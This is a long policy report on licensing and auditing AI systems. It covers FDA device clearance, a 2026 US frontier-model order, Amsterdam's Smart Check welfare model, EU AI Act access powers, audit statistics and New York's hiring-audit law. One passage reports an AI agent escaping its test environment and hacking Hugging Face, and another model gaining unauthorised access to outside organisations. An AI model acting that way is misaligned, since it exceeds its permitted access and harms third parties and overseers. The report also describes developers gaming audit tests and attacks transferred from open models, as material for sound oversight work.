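The United States already requires permission for one class of high-risk AI. A company that wants to sell software for reading X-rays, for instance, must normally get the FDA's permission first. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA authorised its first device with machine learning in 1995 and had authorised 950 by August 2024. Annual authorisations rose from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023. If the FDA has only kept up its 2023 pace, the total is now around 1,450.

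The great majority of devices on the FDA's public list, which records the route each one took, reached the market through a process known as 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, called the "predicate", but does not have to show from scratch that the device is safe and effective. The FDA calls the result clearance. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through a separate procedure, and the riskiest devices need full approval, which requires much stronger evidence.

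Comparing a new device with an earlier one saves a lot of work. If officials already understand one program that detects fractures, they can concentrate on what is different about the next. But the method depends on the quality of the first device, and small losses can add up. If the original program finds 90% of fractures, and officials accept each new one whose detection rate is at most one percentage point below its predecessor's, the fifth successor could go on sale finding only 85%, even though every comparison was correct. A regulator can prevent this by comparing each new program with the original or with a fixed standard.

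Similarity also does not establish how a device will work in a new place. Guha and colleagues warn that software trained in one setting may perform worse over time or with a different population, while approval procedures tend to treat it as fixed and usable everywhere. Their article presents medical devices as the best evidence that a government can license AI, but also as a warning about how much such a licence leaves unresolved.

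### American frontier models in 2026

The most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, came under a different kind of control in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional cybersecurity abilities, which could also help hackers. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

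Under the order, officials develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The arrangement is formally voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

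On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. The wider release followed on 8 July or soon after, when the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light".

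Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Adam Conner also wrote the longer case, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration. The two articles share an author, so they are not independent. In the longer one, Conner argues that no company will treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, but the article reporting this denial, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also describes officials choosing who gets early access. Conner's argument is stronger, because a requirement to get the government's agreement works as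 a licence, whatever its legal name, if companies wait for that agreement for fear of losing their product.

The licence is odd, though, because hardly anyone outside can see its rules. The order uses cyber capability to decide which models are covered. That test measures how much damage a model could help someone do to other people's computers, which is only part of what Malgieri and Pasquale mean by security, and it does not measure discrimination or accuracy. The framework may include further checks. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the document, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that it had not disclosed the text, the testing metrics or a starting date.

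The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. They include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The group had also asked for documents naming the trusted partners and the government's legal authority, which is open to question. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes export-control law as a strained basis for the action against Anthropic, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

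Keeping a cyber benchmark secret has some justification, since publishing it could help developers train their models to pass or show attackers what to aim for. Keeping the list of duties secret is harder to defend. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out. Guha and colleagues described this danger to competition, which arose here without any costly application procedure. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to make the power subject to disclosure and court review.

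### Smart Check, a model that passed and then failed

Amsterdam did not need a licence for its welfare model, but it did most of what a licensing authority would ask for. The city built "Smart Check" to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, aiming to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs what happened. The journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on its confidential data and returned totals for each group.

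The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which stated gender, ethnic background or another legally protected characteristic. An application with a risk score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant in or visit their home.

The city trained the model on past investigations. Staff had used their own judgement to label cases as "investigation-worthy", so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas the ordinary procedure flagged only about 7% of people. Results from such data can look far better than they will in practice. For example, if a model catches 70% of problem cases and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, 70% of its flags would be right when half of all cases are problems,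 but only about 15% would be right when 7% are.

The journalists compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in several ways.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
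| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse than everyone else by the second measure, but better by the other measures. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly between groups.

That was a reasonable choice, but it could not make the model fair in every sense. Judging from the figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had the "investigation-worthy" label, compared with 47% of the Dutch. If the city had fully succeeded and the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would still have flagged about 35% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. A licensing authority that requires proof of "non-discrimination" has to specify which of these measures it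 means, because the choice can determine whether a system gets a licence.

The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Developers then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to others, and they did the opposite among the remaining cases. Most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, although the city had not been trying to change it.

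The corrected model went live in a pilot from June to August 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations mostly increased, and the chance of finding a case worth investigating was almost the same as under the old procedure. Amsterdam announced in late November that it was shelving the project.

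Lighthouse Reports can explain only part of this. The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would account for the extra investigations, and the city could have fixed it. It is much less clear why the bias changed direction. The evidence also has weaknesses, since the city could not reproduce the original split of its data into training and test cases, and some of its new figures differed from those in its bias report. But the city's internal reports support the overall account, and the city had no obvious reason to make its project look worse than it was.

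An authority deciding in May 2023 would probably have granted the licence. The file contained an explainable model, advice from academics and consultants, and a correction that had worked on almost a year of applications. The Dutch government's algorithm register listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages and cited a bias analysis of age, country of birth and nationality. Officials could have verified all of this and still been wrong about how the model would perform that summer, because a licensing review can establish only what is in the file and how the model behaves on the tests somebody chose.

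Regulators might have refused Amsterdam a licence because the system was inappropriate. The city consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Testing could not have settled whether the city should rank these people by suspicion at all.

An authority that did want to proceed could have licensed only the pilot and made the full licence depend on its results. It would also have needed to require caseworkers to keep screening a random share of applications. Smart Check completely replaced the old screening procedure during those three months, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. With that requirement, Amsterdam could have learned whether the model was less fair than its own staff that summer.

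## Obtaining access to the system, its data and its records

Lighthouse Reports could examine Smart Check only because Amsterdam agreed to cooperate. The invented lender's regulator can't count on cooperation, so it needs the right to obtain evidence even when the lender is unwilling to provide it. It also has to know which evidence to ask for.

### What each form of access can settle

Officials can ask for six kinds of evidence, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. In a black-box query, officials send the system an input they have made up and see only the output.

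| Form of access | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What did the developers intend, test and promise? | Whether the running system matches the description |
| Black-box queries | How does the system treat this particular applicant? | Why, and how it treats applicants nobody thought to invent |
| Decision logs | What happened to real applicants, and which version decided? | Whether the decisions were right |
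| Training and outcome data | What did the model learn from, and who repaid? | Whether the people it refused would have repaid |
| Source code and model weights | What does the software compute? | Whether this is the software in use, and what data reach it |
| Interviews with staff | Why did they build it this way, and what did they know about a fault? | Whether they remember correctly and tell the truth |

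Stronger access isn't always more useful. The broken data feed that lowered group B's approval rate is an example. The documents describe the feed as its designers planned it. Officials who type complete applications into a test page will find nothing wrong, because the fault lies upstream of the model, and the source code and weights may look perfect for the same reason. If the logs record the values the model received, they would show that the income field is empty for many people in group B from a certain Tuesday onward. An engineer could then explain in five minutes that the lender changed its data supplier that week.

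Researchers often classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they don't agree on what grey-box means. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind its answers. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means holding the records of a system in use, such as its logs, without the model itself. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore leave a regulator without the logs, so it is safer to list the records by name.

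### Whether black-box tests are enough

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with black-box access and needs the model holder's cooperation to get more. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

Their most basic reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose the lender's model wrongly rejects an unusual kind of applicant who submits one in 10,000 applications. Officials who send 3,000 random test applications have a 74% chance of including no such applicant (0.9999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times). They would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of including one. Queries can therefore prove that a fault exists but can't rule out faults that the tests missed.

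Querying also tests the system only as a whole. If a chatbot declines to give dangerous advice, the auditor can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. When an auditor asks a language model to explain a decision, the explanation tends not to match the reasoning that produced it.

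With white-box access, auditors can calculate how a small change to each input would alter the output and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail, whereas outsiders mostly have to guess. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, on an open model and then transferred them. White-box access also lets auditors retrain a model slightly to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

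Access to a model's internals can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be flattering its users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for flattery. If the auditor could show that nothing inside the model distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt to their politics.

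The paper also proposes "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the training data, source code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. This part of the argument applies best to the lender. Much of the evidence for white-box methods comes from image and language models, whose possible inputs are practically endless, while a credit score built on fifteen facts is far easier to explore with queries. But querying alone could not have revealed that Smart Check's training labels came from caseworkers' own judgement.

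Google argued against source-code access in 2021, telling EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur make a more careful case for queries in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They want every auditor to have at least black-box access, because an answer to a query is evidence about the system itself, the same test works on different lenders' models, and nobody has to reveal a trade secret. They accept that queries can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, but think full access is often unnecessary.

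Cen and Alur treat the audit as a statistical test to work out what further access an auditor needs. The regulator first decides what it will presume, who has to disprove it and how often it can tolerate a wrong verdict, and then asks what evidence could settle the matter. If it presumes that the lender approves both groups at equal rates, decision logs can be enough to overturn that presumption. Logs cannot show whether managers knew of a gap and ignored it, so a regulator investigating that question needs emails and interviews.

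Later work has mostly tried to match access to risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests black-box access for a minor update or a low-risk model and grey-box access when a new model is much more capable, with white-box access as the highest level. In practice, outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Vadlamani and colleagues add that competition is making companies more secretive, although anyone can examine models that developers have partly opened, such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek.

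### What European law lets officials demand

The main power of access to high-risk systems is in Article 74 of the AI Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 74* page. Paragraph 12 requires providers to give market surveillance authorities (the Act's term for most of its regulators) full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need them for their work. Where appropriate, they can get access remotely through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another.

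Paragraph 13 is stricter about source code. Officials must give reasons for their request, and they can see the code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must also have exhausted the tests and checks that the provider's data and documents allow, or found them insufficient. A provider that wants to delay can argue for months about that last condition. It could also argue about whether model weights count as source code, because neither paragraph mentions them. Under Article 21, providers must hand over the decision logs they control when an authority makes a reasoned request.

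If the invented lender is a regulated financial institution, Article 74(6) normally makes its financial supervisor the regulator. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product surveillance, also lets that supervisor carry out unannounced inspections and obtain samples under a false identity. Article 74(5) allows it to do both remotely, so an official could presumably apply for a loan as a fictitious customer. Under Article 77, as amended in July 2026, an equality body that suspects discrimination asks the supervisor for the documents, and the supervisor asks the provider or the lender if it doesn't have them. None of this will yield much before 2 December 2027, when the duties to write the documentation and keep the logs begin to apply to credit scoring.

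The July amendments also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act against the largest AI companies. It alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions that include many financial institutions' systems. Under Article 75a, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order a company to explain its system and keep documents. A company must answer a formal decision but may decline to answer a "simple request", although any answer it gives must be accurate.

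General-purpose models fall under Articles 91 to 93, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Article 91 covers documents and information, Article 92 evaluations of a model, and Article 93 the measures that officials can then request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what officials may ask for in an evaluation, including source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Their access can extend to every level that the provider's own employees have. Officials can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what they tested, which prevents a developer from using the logs to correct only the test answers. Source code is not a last resort in these evaluations, so the AI Office can examine a chatbot's model more closely than a bank supervisor can easily examine the software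 that refuses people loans.

The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, and its strictest rules cover those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires these platforms to explain how their algorithms work and to give regulators the data needed to check compliance. The European Commission can demand information (Article 67), interview people who consent (Article 68), inspect premises (Article 69) and monitor a platform by ordering access to its databases and algorithms (Article 72). The Commission used several of these powers against X in January 2025, when it requested internal documents about the platform's recommender system, ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to that system, and asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs.

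The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to data, whereas the AI Act gives researchers and campaign groups none. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, want to close that gap, at least for high-risk systems. But a right to data is of little use if the company designs the interface badly or withdraws it. Hartmann and colleagues note that Twitter was the most researched social network because its API used to be open. Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, compared access to X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta's platforms and found that outsiders could not verify how the companies moderated or amplified content. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A regulator that relies on an interface built by the operator has the same problem, unless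 it can dictate what the interface provides.

### First uses of the AI Office's powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The title may mislead companies familiar with the voluntary "simple request" for AI systems, because refusing an information request about a model can in itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

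Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed this first use of the powers to the news site Euractiv but did not say which companies had received the questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in October. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

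All these reported uses are requests for information, the weakest form of access. The AI Office is still working out how to obtain deeper access, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

On 12 October, the Commission published draft rules on its proceedings against the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. They mostly concern the accused company's rights. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that they would determine who on the company's side may read the evidence, how officials protect business secrets and how long the Commission has to impose a fine. Operators would get access to the file only through outside advisers. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the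 year. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, broadly supported the rules in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* but asked for stronger protection for third parties who supply information. That request seems fair, because a small rival may hesitate to send evidence if the accused company's lawyers are going to read it.

### Six obstacles

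Operators that resist disclosure usually cite trade secrets first. The common remedy is a duty of confidentiality, which Article 78 of the AI Act imposes on officials. In proceedings about general-purpose models, the Commission can also make a company justify its secrecy claims document by document, and may treat the material as not confidential if the company fails to. Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors are the main risk to trade secrets, since developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers, who know far more. But confidentiality also shuts out the public, so a refused applicant may never see the evidence that would win their case.

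Personal data are a more serious difficulty, because the lender's logs contain people's incomes and debts. Officials can ask for records without names, or follow Amsterdam's example and have the operator run the test and return only totals. But they can't verify totals without seeing at least some of the cases behind them. Checking for discrimination also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many lenders don't record ethnicity. The July amendments to the AI Act help a little. They extend permission to process sensitive data, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, to deployers such as a lender using a bought-in score. But they don't require deployers to use this permission, so a lender can still choose not to record ethnicity.

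Giving auditors access to a model's weights creates a risk of theft. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to examine a model while it stays on the company's servers. Auditors can work on site in a secure room, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends its 300 or more inspectors to nuclear facilities. They can also submit tests through an API that runs them on the real model but prevents copying. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs the finished tests on the real ones. On-site work is expensive, and nobody has yet designed an API that is both flexible and secure enough. Even harmless-looking outputs can sometimes let an outsider reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes about individual requests.

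If the lender bought its score from a vendor, the vendor has the model and training data, and the lender has the records of decisions and repayments. Lenders usually deal with this through a contract in which the vendor promises to cooperate with regulators. A large bank can insist on this, but a small lender may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The AI Act partly avoids the problem by placing the duties in Article 74(12) on the provider, here the vendor. Officials still have to match the two firms' records, which they can't do unless both firms use the same case numbers.

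All these powers are weaker when the evidence is held abroad. The AI Office may enter premises only in the EU. Elsewhere it can demand remote access and threaten a fine, because the rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The threat works if the company wants to keep its European customers, but is much less effective if it would rather leave the EU market or if a law at home forbids it to hand over the data.

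The last obstacle, missing records, is the hardest to remove because no legal power can produce a record that nobody kept. Regulators can order a company to retain its data, but they can't recover what it has already deleted. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short for the lender. If auditors arrive 200 days after the data feed breaks and find only six months of logs, all of those logs will date from after the fault began. The auditors will see a steady approval rate for group B and can't tell that it used to be higher. Longer retention solves this, but it means keeping more sensitive data about people who may have had no contact with the lender since it refused them a loan.

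### An access clause for the invented lender

The regulator could deal with most of these obstacles in advance by making the following clause a condition of the lender's licence.

1. **Records.** For every application, the lender records a case number, the date and time, the versions of the model and the approval threshold, and each input as the model received it, with its source and a mark where a value was missing. It also records the score, the decision, any change by an employee, and later repayments, complaints and corrections. Where the law allows it to hold data on protected groups, it keeps them in a separate file under the same case numbers.
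2. **Retention.** The lender keeps these records for three years after the decision or one year after the loan ends, whichever is later. Once the regulator announces an investigation, the lender deletes nothing relevant to it without permission.
3. **Deadlines.** The lender supplies decision records within two working days and documents and training data within five. Within ten, it provides staff for interview and a test connection to the version that serves customers. It opens the source code and weights to officials, in a secure room, within fifteen working days of a reasoned request.
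4. **Suppliers.** The lender uses a supplier's model only if the supplier has accepted the same duties in writing and keeps a copy of the evidence in the regulator's country.
5. **Refusal.** If the lender refuses an item, it gives its reasons within two working days and proposes another way to answer the same question. An independent adjudicator decides within ten. If the lender still refuses, the regulator may treat the disputed point as proved against it, and may suspend the system for new applications.

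The phrase "as the model received it" is included so that the records show a broken feed, which would be invisible if the lender stored only what applicants had typed. The three-year period leaves time for an audit after a two-year loan ends. At 1,000 applications a day, the lender would accumulate about 1.1 million records over that period. Even at five kilobytes each, they would take up less than six gigabytes and fit on an ordinary phone, so the lender could hardly object to the cost of storage.

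The fifth point draws on Cen and Alur's idea that an audit begins with a presumption. If the lender withholds group B's records, the regulator may presume that the lender treats group B worse, and the lender can rebut this only by producing the records. This presumption is usually a better sanction than suspending the model, because suspension would send 1,000 applications a day to loan officers who may be slower and no fairer.

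A lender could meet every deadline and still hand over incomplete logs. Officials can check for this by collecting refusal letters from 50 applicants, perhaps through a consumer organisation, and looking up each case in the logs. If the lender had left out a random 5% of its refusals, there would be only about an 8% chance of finding all 50.

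## Carrying out an audit of a system in use

Under that access clause, the hypothetical lender's regulator could obtain a year of decision records within two working days. Turning them into a finding that would hold up in a dispute takes longer, because the auditors have to set a criterion, define which decisions count, choose a method, draw a sample, run the test, look for causes, write a report and check that the lender acts on it.

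### Fixing the question before seeing the data

An audit criterion should be specific enough that two auditors with the same records would reach the same answer. "In every month, group B's approval rate is less than three percentage points below group A's" meets this standard, but "The system treats people fairly" is too vague to test. Auditors should write the criterion down before they open the records, because afterwards they can nearly always find one measure that the system fails and another that it passes, as the two sides did in the COMPAS dispute.

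The choice of population can change the result as much as a fault in the software. Suppose 330 people in group B start an application each day, and 30 of them give up when the website asks for another payslip. Nobody in group A gives up. If the auditors count only completed applications, the system approves 180 out of 300 people in group B, or 60%, the same as in group A. If they count everyone who started, it approves 180 out of 330, or about 55%. The first figure describes the scoring model and the second the lender's whole service, so the auditors need to decide which they are auditing.

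Auditors also have to decide which uses of the system to examine. Vadlamani and colleagues note that an audit may cover only reasonable use, which leaves open what counts as reasonable. If loan officers have started using a personal-loan score to assess small businesses, the auditors could treat that as misuse outside their remit or as their most important finding.

### Six ways of collecting evidence

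*Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes six methods that researchers and journalists have developed and that a regulator could use to inspect online platforms.

| Method | What auditors do | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the source code or a plain-English version of it | What the developers wanted the system to do, including what it optimises | The code can be huge, and its effects are hard to see from reading it |
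| User survey | Ask users about their experience | Which problems deserve a closer look | People misremember, and their answers rarely show what caused a problem |
| Scraping audit | Collect what a website displays, using a program that clicks and scrolls | How often something appears, and for whom | A small change to the site's layout can break the program |
| API audit | Request data through the operator's programming interface | The same, with less effort | The interface may not offer the data that auditors need |
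| Sock-puppet audit | Use programs that pose as users | What a particular kind of user would see | Simulated users are only a rough substitute for real ones |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Collect data from volunteers as they use the service | What real users see, and whether it differs between them | Each platform needs its own collection tool |

In a sock-puppet audit of the lender, auditors would submit applications from pairs of fictitious people who differ only in something that signals their group, such as a name or a postcode. If the system approves one and refuses the other, the auditors know the signal made the difference, which they could not learn from a gap in real approval rates. But they can't tell from this test how many real applicants the signal affects.

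Volunteers' data have the opposite weakness, because the cases are real but may not be typical. Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants in group B, and refused applicants are twice as likely as approved ones to send their decision letters to a consumer organisation. Only 43% of the letters the organisation receives from this group will be approvals, even though nothing is wrong. Auditors should therefore use volunteers' data to find problems or check the lender's logs, but not to estimate approval rates.

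Some of these weaknesses disappear when the auditor has legal powers. A researcher can only use the interface a platform offers, while a regulator could order the platform to build a better one. Even so, the Ada Lovelace Institute doesn't think technical methods are enough on their own. It wants inspectors to examine a company's policies and the processes that carry them out, as well as the outcomes, which means reading documents and interviewing staff.

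### How many decisions to examine

Suppose the auditors want to be able to detect the milder version of the broken data feed, in which the system approves 60% of group A and 55% of group B. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two groups' true rates are equal (the significance level). They also want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five points if it exists (the power of the test). The number of decisions they need from each group is

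*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much approval decisions vary by chance, and the last is the size of the gap. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

Group B accounts for 300 decisions a day, so the auditors need about five days of its records. If they use all the decisions from group A, the larger group, over the same days, they need only about 1,100 from group B, or less than four days' worth.

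Suppose the sample shows exactly these rates. The gap is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The lender still passes the four-fifths benchmark, because its impact ratio (a group's approval rate divided by the highest group's) is 0.92, well above 0.80. It would fail only if group B's approval rate dropped below 48%. At exactly 48%, the lender would still pass, even though the system would wrongly refuse 36 people in group B every day.

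The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the auditors count. If a lender approves 95% of group A and 85% of group B, the ratio is 0.89, but people in group B are three times as likely to be refused. The benchmark may be useful for deciding which of a hundred employers or lenders to look at first, but it is a poor definition of fair treatment.

Large samples create a different problem. With a full year of the lender's records, the auditors could reliably detect a gap of half a percentage point, and very few real systems have a smaller one. They would find a "statistically significant" difference in almost every system, so the criterion has to define in advance how large a gap matters.

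Testing each month separately makes it easier to find a fault that began late in the year, but twelve tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by twelve. The required sample then rises to about 2,680 decisions per group per month, which is still well below the 9,000 or so that group B supplies.

Since the records are electronic, the auditors could analyse all of them. They need to sample when a person has to read each file. At 20 minutes per file, reading 1,530 files from each group would take one person over 1,000 hours, or more than half a year of work.

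### From a gap to its cause

A gap is a reason to look further, and the auditors could start by plotting approval rates by date, branch and data source. Suppose they find that the income data for 60 of the 300 people in group B each day comes from a new supplier, and that the system approves only 21 of these people instead of the usual 36. It approves the rest of group B at the normal 60% rate, so the 15 missing approvals account for the entire drop.

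This is strong evidence but not proof, since the lender may have introduced the new supplier in a town where people had just lost their jobs. The auditors can test this by rerunning the same 60 applications with correct income data and changing nothing else. If the system now approves 36, the feed was the cause, but if it still approves 21, the auditors need another explanation.

The auditors' report should give the criterion, the population, the period, the versions of the system, the number of records excluded and why, and the result with its margin of error, in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. It should also set a deadline for each remedy. In this case the lender would repair the feed, rerun every application since the change of supplier and invite back the people it wrongly refused.

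Checking the repair takes a little longer than finding the fault. If the auditors take another 1,530 decisions per group and find identical approval rates, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3.5 points, so the lender could still be breaking a three-point limit. To rule that out, they need about 2,050 decisions per group, or a week of group B's records. Many auditors would simply report "no significant difference", but a very small sample usually gives that result too.

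### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), the law was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

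The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The city's rule includes a worked example that pools applicants from several employers. In that example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979.

The combined groups in the same example show how sensitive these ratios can be to a single selection. White men have the highest selection rate, at 52.2%. The tool selects 95 of 226 Black men, a ratio of 0.806, and with one fewer it would have been 0.797. It selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.789, and with one more it would have been about 0.90. The rule allows auditors to leave groups that make up less than 2% of the data out of the ratios. This is statistically sensible, but it means the smallest minorities may get no protection from the audit.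 The rule does not require confidence intervals, which would have been a better way to handle small groups.

When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can hide a large disparity among the highest scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, even if the top 20 scores all belong to men. An employer who interviews only the top 20 would then interview no women.

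The law sets no pass mark. Under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on an audit's results, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The required calculations leave out age and disability.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) summarises a study of 391 employers by Wright and colleagues. Only 5% had posted an audit report, and 96% of the posted audits had impact ratios above 0.80. The other 95% of employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because the city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is exempt, but nobody outside the company can check whether it does so. Wright and colleagues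 use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit may mean either a violation or an exemption.

The 96% figure is just as hard to interpret. An employer whose audit goes badly has good reason to drop the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it, so the published audits probably over-represent favourable results.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 on two years of enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints, so the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. One caller was told to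 complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had published the results. DLA Piper adds that DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

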